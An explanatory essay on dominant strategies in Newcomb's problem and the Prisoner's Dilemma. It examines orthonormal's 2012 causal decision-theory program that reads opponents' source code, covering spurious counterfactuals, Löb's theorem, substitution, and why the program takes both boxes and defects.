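# Dominant strategies and the causal program that reads source code: why it takes both boxes and defects

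## What is a dominant strategy, and why do Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma each have one?

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices, a dominant strategy is an option that serves a player best whatever anyone else does. Players often have to work out what the others will do before they can choose, while the others are trying to do the same. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to guess, because no guess about the others could change the answer. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma each offer such a strategy. They are puzzles because two players who both use it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or one who uses it in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is good, can expect to leave with less money than players who do not.

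In April 2012, orthonormal, a contributor to the internet forum LessWrong, described a program that plays games against other programs after reading their source code. The program follows causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. According to orthonormal, it always picks a dominant strategy where one exists, so it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether that is true, and whether it counts for or against such a program, depends first on what "dominant" means.

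### Payoff tables and dominance

Game theorists represent a simple game as a payoff table. The rows list one player's options, the columns list the other's, and each cell gives the players' payoffs for that pair of choices. The table below follows an example in the open-access textbook by Bonanno (2015) and shows only the row player's payoffs.

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
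| **B** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A best response is the option that gives the highest payoff against a given move of the other party. A is the best response to E, giving 3 where B and C give 2, and it is also the best response to F and G. An option is strictly dominant if it gives more than every other option whatever the other party does, so A is strictly dominant. B dominates C only weakly, because it gives more against F but the same against E and G. A weakly dominant strategy never gives less than any other option, and it gives more than each of them against at least one move. Strictly dominant strategies also meet that definition, so by convention "weakly dominant" on its own means weakly but not strictly.

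Textbook definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. If the table had a fourth row identical to A, no option would be strictly dominant. Both copies would be weakly dominant under Bonanno's definition, which lets two options tie everywhere, but not under the narrower definition just given. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa's *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) define a strictly dominant strategy as the unique best response to every possible move of the others. This definition is more useful for a program that predicts a move and then looks for the best response to it.

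The final round of the British game show *Golden Balls* gives another example of weak dominance. Two players each secretly choose a ball marked "split" or "steal". In Bonanno's version, the prize is $100,000. If both split, they get $50,000 each; if only one steals, that player takes everything; if both steal, they get nothing. If Steven steals, Sarah gets nothing whichever ball she picks. If Steven splits, she gets $50,000 by splitting and $100,000 by stealing. Stealing is therefore weakly dominant for her if she cares only about her own winnings. Bonanno rightly insists on this condition. If Sarah instead likes the even split best, and would rather Steven get the money than nobody, *Split* is her strictly dominant strategy. Dominance depends on the payoffs, which are supposed to include everything the player cares about, so someone who objects that the dominant choice is unkind is usually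 assuming different payoffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. If both players have strictly dominant strategies, those two strategies form the only Nash equilibrium. Weakly dominant strategies also form an equilibrium, but there may be others. If Sarah and Steven are both greedy, they are in equilibrium when both steal, but also when Sarah splits and Steven steals, because Sarah gets nothing whether she splits or steals.

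Many games have equilibria but no dominant strategy. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives each hunter a payoff of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for waiting alone for the stag. Each hunter's best response is to hunt whatever the other hunts, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Dominance therefore doesn't help a hunter who has no idea what the partner will do.

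### The same table twice

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells who can each confess or stay silent. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. Staying silent is now called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a player's four payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector.

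The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need prison terms, and the philosopher David Lewis (1979) replaced them with money in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Each player sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. Leaving it earns that player nothing but gives the other player $1,000,000. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting, and leaving it counts as cooperating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

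The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and who may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the forecast was one box, and nothing if the forecast was both. The agent knows all this.

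Written out from the chooser's side, the two problems fill the same cells with the same amounts.

| | Other player cooperates / predictor foresaw one box | Other player defects / predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate / take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect / take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| **Gain from the lower option** | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem are strictly dominant because each adds exactly $1,000 in every column, on top of whatever the other party has already determined.

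The two problems differ in the other party's payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners have payoff tables of the same form, so defection is dominant for each and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although each would prefer mutual cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, the story gives the predictor no payoff. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, proposes to treat the predictor as a player who prefers true forecasts to false ones. On that assumption, the only equilibrium is for the agent to take both boxes and the predictor to forecast it. But this predictor is equally satisfied with either correct forecast and so, unlike a second prisoner, loses nothing when the agent takes both. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accordingly counts as dilemmas only those versions in which the predictor would also have preferred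 that the agent take one box, as forecast.

### Nozick's two principles

Nozick was interested in the problem because it brings two principles that usually agree into conflict. The principle of dominance is that a chooser should take the option that does better in every column, which here means both boxes. The principle of expected utility is that a chooser should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. The standard calculation in Nozick's day used the probability of each outcome given the act.

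Suppose, with Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let a dollar stand for a unit of value. An agent who takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding it full, and an agent who takes both has a 1% chance of finding it full:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

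Expected utility, calculated this way, favours one box by a factor of ninety. Dominance still favours both.

The trouble arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Write *p* for the probability that the forecast is right, whichever act the agent performs. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*. Taking both is worth 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. The two are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, that is, when *p* = 0.5005. So by this calculation, taking one box is worth more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

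Lewis gives a more general condition, which allows the predictor to be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Let *a* be the probability of a correct forecast given one box, *b* the probability of a correct forecast given both, and *r* the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. Taking one box has the higher expected value exactly when the average of *a* and *b* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. A predictor who identifies every two-boxer but only 1% of one-boxers still meets this condition, with an average of 50.5%. The expected value is then $10,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

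The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand, and it rises as the two prizes get closer in size. Badici reduces the larger prize to $1,100 and leaves the smaller at $1,000, so *r* is about 0.91 and the required accuracy rises to 95.45%. Taking both boxes is still strictly dominant, because the size of the prizes and the accuracy of the predictor affect whether the two principles conflict, but not which option is dominant.

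Decision theorists have mostly responded by asking which probabilities belong in the sum. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, leads one to expect the best outcome. Its adherents use the conditional probabilities above, so they take one box and cooperate with a partner whose choice is likely enough to match their own. Causal decision theorists reply that the act doesn't influence the forecast or the other prisoner, so the probability of the million must be the same for both options. They take both boxes and defect. If that probability is *q*, the expected payoff is $1,000,000*q* for one box and $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 for both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the expected-value calculation now agrees with dominance. This agreement depends on treating the columns as independent of the act, an assumption that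 dominance reasoning always needs.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Nozick observed in 1969 that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Are the two puzzles one?

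The shared payoff table might be a coincidence, since many situations have a dominant option without being puzzling. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma's payoff structure as that of a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued more strongly that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

In both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chooser may take or leave a thousand dollars and may also receive a million, but nothing the chooser does now affects whether the million comes. The cases differ only in the rule for the million. The chooser receives it in the dilemma if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand, and in Newcomb's problem if and only if someone predicted that the chooser would leave the thousand.

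Lewis then removes the inessential features of the prediction. It can be made before, during or after the choice, provided the chooser cannot influence it. Nor does anybody have to form a belief about the chooser. A machine could fill the box according to the result of some process, as long as that result *could* support a prediction. The obvious process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The replica may be crude, since an average accuracy just above 50.05% is enough. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. With that replica, the rule for the million in Newcomb's problem becomes the rule in the dilemma.

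If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box because one-boxers usually get their million should also cooperate with a like-minded partner, because people who cooperate with like-minded partners usually meet with cooperation. Anyone who takes both boxes because the choice can't affect whether the money is there should defect, however alike the prisoners are. Lewis held the second view. His argument also undercuts the complaint that Newcomb's problem is science fiction, since people face Prisoner's Dilemmas all the time. The two ways of reasoning also conflict when the payoffs are ordinary. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner who is 80% confident that the partner will choose alike. Both get five years if both confess and one year if both keep silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight years. The prisoner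 should therefore expect 4 years after confessing and 2.4 after keeping silent, although confessing leads to a shorter sentence whatever the partner does.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "another person in the same predicament" to "a replica". Many people in Prisoner's Dilemmas have no reason to treat the other player as a guide to their own choice, since they may know that the other thinks quite differently or that both tend to choose at random. Lewis conceded in a footnote that where the players fall short of the threshold, it is rational to defect on any view. He thought such a case might still count as a Newcomb problem, but it is unclear what remains of the problem once everybody agrees on the answer.

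Jordan Howard Sobel sharpened the objection in 1985 with a case that Badici discusses at length. Two players can be almost certain to act alike without either choice being evidence about the other. Suppose a prisoner is 99% sure of cooperating and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the partner will cooperate. The chance that they act alike is then about 98%. Yet if the prisoner defected, the partner would still be 99% likely to cooperate, so on Lewis's figures defecting is worth $991,000 and cooperating $990,000. The evidential calculation now favors defecting by the same $1,000 as the dominance argument. Lewis needs one player's choice to be evidence about the other's, and a high chance of agreement does not guarantee that.

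Badici accepts the example but denies that it counts against Lewis, who was writing about players who reason alike, not just players who end up acting alike. This seems to be a correct reading of Lewis. It also limits what Lewis established. A Prisoner's Dilemma between sufficiently similar reasoners is fully a Newcomb's problem, while one between strangers has the same payoff table and dominant strategy but not the conflict.

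José Luis Bermúdez objects that if the prisoners are confident enough of their similarity for each to treat the other as a simulation, the two outcomes in which they choose differently become practically impossible, and they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. The 50.05% threshold supports this reply, since all four outcomes remain realistic possibilities at that level. The objection is stronger against perfect copies, whose choices cannot differ.

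A causal agent defects even when it knows that the other player reasons the same way it does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, two such agents decide in separate rooms. With Lewis's payoffs, each reasons that its choice will not change its twin's and defects for the extra $1,000, so both get $1,000. Orthonormal's *Decision Theories*, an introduction that preceded the April 2012 program, makes the same point about a causal agent paired with a copy of itself. The agent defects, although it could prove that both copies must choose alike.

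## How does a program that reads source code make a causal decision?

We can know that a causal agent defects against its own copy without knowing how it reaches that decision. As orthonormal notes in *Decision Theories*, causal decision theory is a class of theories, not a single procedure. It leaves open what an agent should expect of other agents, who may be forming expectations about it in turn. An agent can sometimes treat another agent as a fixed fact or a random variable, as it would treat the weather, but the other agent may then be able to exploit it. Anyone who writes an actual program has to specify how the agent forms these expectations.

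Programs also make it possible to study players who can inspect each other's reasoning. A company can read another company's bylaws, and one software system can read another's source code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give these examples and call the study of such cases open-source game theory. Orthonormal compared this situation to the Cold War, in which each power had spies in the other's government.

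### The tournament

Orthonormal followed the introduction with a more formal sequence of posts, also titled *Decision Theories*, which begins by describing a tournament. A programmer submits a program, X, which meets other programs one at a time in a series of games. Call the opponent in the current round Y and the game G. X chooses among options x₁, x₂ and so on, and Y among y₁, y₂ and so on. U(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the payoff to X's programmer when X outputs xᵢ and Y outputs yⱼ, and V(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the payoff to Y's programmer. The tournament has four main rules:

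- X and Y choose separately, and each has its own source of random numbers.
- The payoffs depend on the two outputs and on nothing else, so a payoff table can represent every game.
- Each program can read the source code of the other program and of the game.
- Neither program can remember earlier rounds or change its own code.

Most opponents come from other programmers who want prizes for themselves. The field also includes special programs, such as one that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one that acts as Newcomb's predictor. It may also include exact copies of X, but X's programmer does not collect what the copies win. There are plenty of prizes, so nobody gains by making others lose. The aim is the highest average payoff per round.

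One reader objected that no program could be best in such a tournament. Whatever decision theory D a program uses, somebody could write an opponent that defects against users of D and cooperates with everyone else, so that D does worse than any other theory. Orthonormal replied that neither an opponent designed to maximize its own payoff nor one that always makes the same move would behave this way. The analysis therefore assumes that X and Y are both written to earn as much as possible. This restriction is reasonable, but it limits the results to opponents of that kind.

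When G runs X, it passes X the code of G, X's player number, and the code of Y. X also needs its own text, because it cannot predict a program that reads X without having the text that program will read. X's programmer can provide this through quining, in which a program stores a template of itself with a gap and reconstructs its full text by copying the template into the gap.

Finally, X has an inference module, a component that tries to prove statements about code. For each statement, it returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and whenever it returns "true" or "false", it is correct. An automated theorem prover with a time limit would qualify.

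X must be able to answer "unknown", because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem both imply that no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. The standard way to defeat a module is to run it on a modified version of itself, built so that any correct answer would produce a contradiction. Something similar might happen by accident in the tournament if X and Y are each trying to deduce what the other will do. Still, a module can deduce the output of many programs, and it should easily do so for one that always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors.

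### The naive program

An obvious way to use such a module is to work out what each option leads to and then take the best one. Orthonormal calls this naive decision theory. The program has three steps:

1. For each option xᵢ, try to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then U = uᵢ".
2. If this succeeds for every option, output the option with the highest uᵢ.
3. If it fails for any option, play X's part in a Nash equilibrium.

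The program seems to risk little, since it falls back on an equilibrium when its proofs run out. But it can fail even in a game with no opponent. Suppose that G pays $1 if X outputs *a* and $10 if X outputs *b*. The programmer expects X to go through these steps:

1. Prove "if X outputs *a*, then U = 1".
2. Prove "if X outputs *b*, then U = 10".
3. Output *b*.

The following steps are just as consistent:

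1. Prove "X outputs *a*".
2. Prove "if X outputs *a*, then U = 1".
3. Prove "if X outputs *b*, then U = 0".
4. Output *a*.

The statement about *b* is true, though it looks false because G pays $10 for *b*. In the logic that theorem provers ordinarily use, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. X outputs *a*, so every statement that begins "if X outputs *b*" is true, including "if X outputs *b*, then U = 10" and the same statement with −1,000 in place of 10. X's choice depends on which of these statements its search reaches first. If it reaches the one with 0, it compares 1 with 0 and outputs *a*, as it had proved it would. X has made no logical mistake, but it has earned $1 when it could have had $10.

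Orthonormal calls the statement about *b* a spurious counterfactual. It looks like a claim about what would have happened, but it is true only because X does not output *b*. A valid module can prove such a statement only about an option that X rejects. If X did output *b*, then "if X outputs *b*, then U = 0" would be false, and a valid module could not prove it. X is therefore always right about the payoff of the option it takes, and nothing in its later experience would reveal the error.

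### How a program can come to prove its own mistake

The weak point in this story seems to be its first step, because it is not obvious how X could prove that it outputs *a* before comparing the options. The explanation usually involves a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, a statement is provable if it can be proved from the assumption that it is provable. That assumption does not help to prove most statements, but it does help with a statement that would become true if someone proved it, and a program that acts on proofs about its own actions gives rise to many of these. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* gives the example of an agent for which a proof that it goes left would be a reason to go left, since the proof would also let it derive a payoff of −10 for going right. By Löb's theorem, the agent does go left.

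The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces Patrick LaVictoire's guide to the theorem. LaVictoire explains that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

In March 2012, twelve days before orthonormal published the causal program, another LessWrong contributor showed in detail how the error can arise. Cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, was writing about updateless decision theory, a rival of causal decision theory, but the example applies to any agent that acts on proofs of this kind. The game pays 5 for option 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate search program hands the agent a proof. The agent checks it, and if it is a valid proof that some option is best, the agent takes that option. The search program looks only for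 a proof of one statement, S: "if the agent takes option 1, it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable. The search program goes through all possible proofs, so it will find a proof of S.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes option 1.
3. The game pays 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent did take option 1.
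4. So if S is provable, S is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The search program finds the proof, and the agent takes option 1 and gets 5.

The search program returns a valid proof, but it causes harm by skipping every proof that favours another option. Cousin_it thought a programmer could produce the same result by accident. Suppose the game performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. Any natural proof in favour of the better option must follow that calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can ignore the calculation and stay about as short as before. A module that starts with the options likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first.

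Orthonormal asked whether a game's code could mislead an agent that goes through proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one that shows some option to be best. In a comment on cousin_it's post, gRR proved that it could. In gRR's game, the code searches for a proof, up to some very large length, that the agent takes option 1. The search uses the agent's own axioms plus the assumption that those axioms are consistent. If the code finds a proof, the agent gets 5 for option 1 and nothing for any other option. If it finds none, the agent gets 10 for option 2 and nothing for any other option. gRR used Löb's theorem to show that the search succeeds and that the agent takes option 1. An agent that took option 2 would have got 10, because no sound search could have proved that it took option 1.

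Both examples are contrived, and neither shows how often a program with an ordinary theorem prover would go wrong. But rival programmers in the tournament have a reason to contrive such cases. If X's code became public in advance, they could try to write opponents that make X undervalue every option except the one they want it to choose.

### Repairs that do not work

*Decision Theories* explains why forbidding X to prove anything about its own output fails. Statements about numbers can encode statements about programs, so X might prove something that looks like ordinary arithmetic but also describes X. No module can recognize every such encoding of itself.

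X could instead prove only how Y responds to each of its options, in statements of the form "if X outputs xᵢ, then Y outputs yⱼ", and look up the payoffs in a table. Orthonormal could not see how to exploit this version in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma. But X would have to get the table from a trusted source, since it could not safely work out the payoffs from the game's code. X could also still prove spurious statements about Y's response, which could lead it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or to defect against itself.

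Commenters on the post discussed a stranger rule, which requires X to take an option as soon as X proves that it won't. Taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false, so a program with consistent axioms never finds such a proof, and the spurious counterfactuals that depend on it never arise. One commenter found the rule alarming, since a president who proved that he would not push the nuclear button would have to push it. Defenders correctly replied that this cannot happen in a consistent system, but their reply relies heavily on the system being consistent.

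The difficulty goes beyond this tournament. If X is deterministic, only one output is logically possible, so asking about any other output means asking what would follow from an impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such statements counterpossibles and argue that a decision theory for intelligent agents that are part of their own environment needs an account of them. They discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search. Contributors to LessWrong were still proposing solutions to spurious counterfactuals in 2023. Orthonormal's causal program does not solve this general problem, but makes decisions without asking the question that causes it.

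### Substitution

The code of G uses the outputs of X and Y at certain points to calculate the payoffs. Substitution means replacing those outputs with fixed values and running the calculation. Replacing X's output with xᵢ and Y's with yⱼ gives U(xᵢ, yⱼ) and V(xᵢ, yⱼ). X can do this for every pair of options to build the whole payoff table.

In the game where the naive program failed, putting in *a* gives 1 and putting in *b* gives 10. Neither result has the form "if X outputs ...", and neither depends on what X actually outputs, so a proof that X outputs *a* would not change them.

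Substituting *b* for X's output is different from assuming that X outputs *b*. When the naive program makes that assumption, it joins everything else that the module can prove about X, which may include the fact that X outputs *a*. The two contradict each other, and from a contradiction the module can derive any payoff. Substitution removes the reference to X's code before the reasoning begins, so the fixed value has nothing to contradict. In the discussion of the April 2012 post, orthonormal gave the example of a calculator. A calculator that works out 2 + 3 will display 5, but one that works out what it is going to display for 2 + 3 can display 42 and be right.

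Substitution requires payoffs to depend only on the outputs. The game that gRR wrote does not strictly meet this requirement, because its code also searches for proofs about the agent's program. Replacing the agent's output with a fixed value would not change that search, which would still refer to the real agent.

### The causal program step by step

With a reliable payoff table, X can look for the best response to Y's move. The causal program works like this:

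1. Compute the payoff table of G by substitution.
2. Choose a Nash equilibrium of that table as a default.
3. Try to deduce what Y outputs when it runs on the code of G and the code of X.
4. If this succeeds, and Y's output is *y*, compare U(x₁, *y*), U(x₂, *y*) and so on, and output the option with the highest payoff.
5. If it fails, play X's part in the default equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, X can earn more by deducing how Y plays. In equilibrium each player throws each shape a third of the time, and with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the average payoff is 0. If X deduces that Y always throws rock, it throws paper and earns 1 every time. If Y chooses at random, X can deduce the probabilities and compare the average payoff of each shape. For example, if Y throws rock half the time and scissors half the time, rock averages 0.5, paper 0 and scissors −0.5, so X throws rock.

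In the stag hunt, where no option is dominant, X's move depends on Y's. If X deduces that Y will hunt stag, it hunts stag, which yields 4 rather than the 3 from hare. If it deduces that Y will hunt hare, it hunts hare, which yields 3 rather than 0. If it can deduce nothing, the result depends on which equilibrium is the default. Defaulting to hare guarantees X 3 but rules out 4, while defaulting to stag risks getting nothing if Y hunts hare. When the other player does not play its part of an equilibrium, playing one's own part offers protection only in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The default is likely to matter most when Y is about as sophisticated as X, because each program's attempt to predict the other is then most likely to end in "unknown".

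Some circularity remains because Y may base its move on X's code, so a proof about Y may depend on a proof about X. In a stag hunt between two such programs, X might prove that Y hunts hare by first proving that X itself does. This could lead both programs to the worse equilibrium, but it could not produce a spurious counterfactual, because the module proves only true statements. If it proves that Y hunts hare, then Y does hunt hare, and the payoffs X compares are the correct ones from the table.

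### What makes the program causal

Causal decision theory uses probabilities that depend on the option causally, not merely as evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* gives an example in which an agent's palm reading reflects its destiny, and the agent can pay $10 for surgery that guarantees a good reading. The agent receives $100 if its destiny is good and $10 if it is not, minus the cost of any surgery. The essay represents this as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's program is at the node labelled "Surgery?", which has an arrow to the reading but none to the destiny.

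A causal program sets its own point in the graph to "yes" and then to "no", and recalculates only what lies downstream. If a good destiny has a probability of 50%, refusing surgery is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $10 = $55. Having surgery is worth $45, because the probability of a good destiny is still 50%. The calculation leaves out the fact that a good reading is evidence of a good destiny in people who have not had surgery.

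In the tournament, X's output has an arrow to the payoffs but none to Y's output. X's code does have an arrow to Y's output, because Y has read that code. When the causal program compares its options, it changes X's output and recalculates the payoff while holding X's code and Y's output fixed. In the payoff table, it finds the column for Y's output and compares only the payoffs in that column. Orthonormal's remark that the program always picks a dominant strategy relies on this comparison.

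A causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem does much the same thing: she assigns a probability *q* to the million being in the box and uses the same *q* for both options. When X deduces Y's move, its *q* is in effect 0 or 1. When it fails, it has no probability to use, and causal decision theory does not supply one, so orthonormal uses the default equilibrium instead. A program that estimated the probability of each of Y's moves and maximized expected payoff would be just as causal.

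### Holding out for a better result

Orthonormal claimed that no opponent Y can exploit the causal program X. This means that when X plays against Y, either X earns at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for X, or Y earns no more than in that equilibrium. The claim holds in many games but not all. In the table below, each cell lists X's payoff first and Y's second.

| | y₁ | y₂ |
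|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **x₂** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

y₁ is strictly dominant for Y, and X's best response to it is x₁, so the only equilibrium gives each player 2. Now suppose that Y's programmer submits a program that always outputs y₂. X deduces this and plays its best response, x₂, which gives X 1 and Y 3. X gets less than in the equilibrium and Y gets more, even though Y plays a strictly dominated option. The same pattern occurs in markets where one firm can commit to a level of output before its competitor decides. The causal program lets its opponent act as the first firm, because it adapts to whatever it can predict.

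In a note to the April 2012 post, orthonormal describes a variant that adapts less readily. It plays its best response only if that is worth more than the default equilibrium, and otherwise plays its part in the default. In the game above, its best response to y₂ is worth only 1, so it plays x₁ and both sides get nothing. A programmer who expects this has no reason to submit the program that always outputs y₂. But if Y was never going to respond to X's code, X loses the 1 it could have had.

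Two programs of this kind can also fail to reach an agreement that would leave both better off. Suppose players X and Y earn something only if they choose the same option. One option gives X 2 and Y 1, and the other gives X 1 and Y 2. If each program defaults to the equilibrium that favours its own programmer, neither will accept a payoff of 1, and both get 0 in every round.

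## Does the causal program always choose the dominant strategy?

Orthonormal stated without proof that the causal program always picks a dominant strategy. This is true if the strategy is strictly dominant and the program can read the payoffs, but it can fail if the strategy is only weakly dominant. Orthonormal's claim that no opponent can exploit the program also depends on dominance, because an opponent can exploit it only in games where the program has no strictly dominant strategy.

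### The proof for strict dominance

Let *d* be X's strictly dominant option, meaning that U(*d*, *y*) is greater than U(*x*, *y*) for every other option *x* and every move *y* that Y could make. The causal program chooses *d* both when it has deduced Y's move and plays a best response, and when it has not and plays its part in a default Nash equilibrium.

Suppose X has deduced that Y outputs *y*. X compares the payoffs in that column of the table, and *d* has the highest.

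Y may instead choose at random, in which case X deduces the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on of Y's moves and compares average payoffs. The average lead of *d* over another option *x* is

*q*₁[U(*d*, *y*₁) − U(*x*, *y*₁)] + *q*₂[U(*d*, *y*₂) − U(*x*, *y*₂)] + …

Every bracket is positive and the probabilities add up to 1, so the total is positive. If *d* leads by 1 in one column and by 5 in the other, its average lead is between 1 and 5 whatever the probabilities are.

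Now suppose that X has deduced nothing and falls back on its default equilibrium. If X's strategy in that equilibrium gave some other option *x* a probability *p* greater than zero, X could move that probability to *d* and gain *p* times the average advantage of *d* over *x*. But in a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so X plays *d* with certainty in every equilibrium. A game may still have several equilibria, for example when Y has two equally good replies to *d*, but they differ only in what Y does. The choice of default therefore doesn't affect X's move here, although it can in the stag hunt.

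The proof also covers the variant that plays its best response only if that yields a higher payoff than the default equilibrium. Otherwise, the variant plays X's part in that equilibrium. Both actions are *d*, so the variant plays *d* either way.

### What the program learns about its opponent makes no difference

The proof doesn't require X's deductions about Y to be correct. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes that its proof system proves only true statements, so a successful proof guarantees how the opponent behaves. Orthonormal makes the same assumption about the inference module, and in most games X needs that assumption to hold. But in a game with a strictly dominant option, X would still output *d* even if a faulty module "proved" that a defector will cooperate.

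In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that tosses a coin, and a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues call a program "constant" if it ignores its input and always makes the same move. X does use its input, and may spend a long time trying to prove things about Y, but it then defects, as a constant defector would have done at once.

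Opponents may still treat the two programs differently. Suppose Y cooperates unless it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program defects. A proof that the constant defector defects is very short. A proof that X defects must cover the payoff table and both of X's routes to a decision, so it may exceed Y's limit. If it does, Y defects against the constant defector and cooperates with X, although both defect.

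A similar argument shows that X never plays a strictly dominated option, even in a game where no option is dominant. An option can be strictly dominated by a mixture of others without being worse than any single one of them. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example in which the row player has three options:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 |
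| **Down** | 1 | 1 |

*Down* is strictly dominated, even though it beats *Middle* against *Left* and beats *Up* against *Right*. A player who tosses a coin between *Up* and *Middle* averages 1.5 in both columns, which is more than *Down* yields in either. Whatever probabilities X assigns to the columns, the coin toss has a higher average than *Down*, so at least one of *Up* and *Middle* does too. *Down* is therefore never a best response and is never played in an equilibrium.

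In a finite two-player game, an option is a best response to some mixture of the opponent's moves exactly when no mixture of the player's own options strictly dominates it. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* credits this result to David Pearce, who published it in 1984. So X might play any option that passes this test against a suitable opponent, or at least find it tied for best. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare conclude that players' rationality implies only that they avoid strictly dominated options.

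### Ties

With weak dominance, the proof fails in both branches because the lead of *d* over another option may be zero. The final round of *Golden Balls* is an example. In the table below, X takes Sarah's place and Y takes Steven's, and both care only about their own winnings. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with X's first.

| | Y splits | Y steals |
|---|---|---|
| **X splits** | 50, 50 | 0, 100 |
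| **X steals** | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |

Stealing is weakly dominant for X, but the program's instructions allow it to choose the equilibrium in which X splits and Y steals as its default. If it chooses that default and cannot deduce what Y will do, it splits. If Y also splits, X gets $50,000 instead of the $100,000 it could have won by stealing.

X can also split after a successful deduction. If it proves that Y will steal, both of its options pay zero, and an instruction to output the option with the highest payoff does not determine which one it picks. Code that keeps the first of several equal options might well output "split". X loses nothing by splitting, since its deduction about Y is correct, but Y receives $100,000 that it would not otherwise have received.

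The variant with a threshold can make a worse mistake. Suppose that both of X's options give it 5 against *y*₂, while against *y*₁ the weakly dominant option gives it 1 and the other gives it 0. Suppose also that the default is an equilibrium in which X plays the dominated option and Y plays *y*₂. If the variant deduces that Y will play *y*₁, its best response gives it only 1, which is less than its payoff of 5 in the default. It therefore plays the dominated option, as the default specifies, and gets 0, whereas the ordinary causal program would have got 1.

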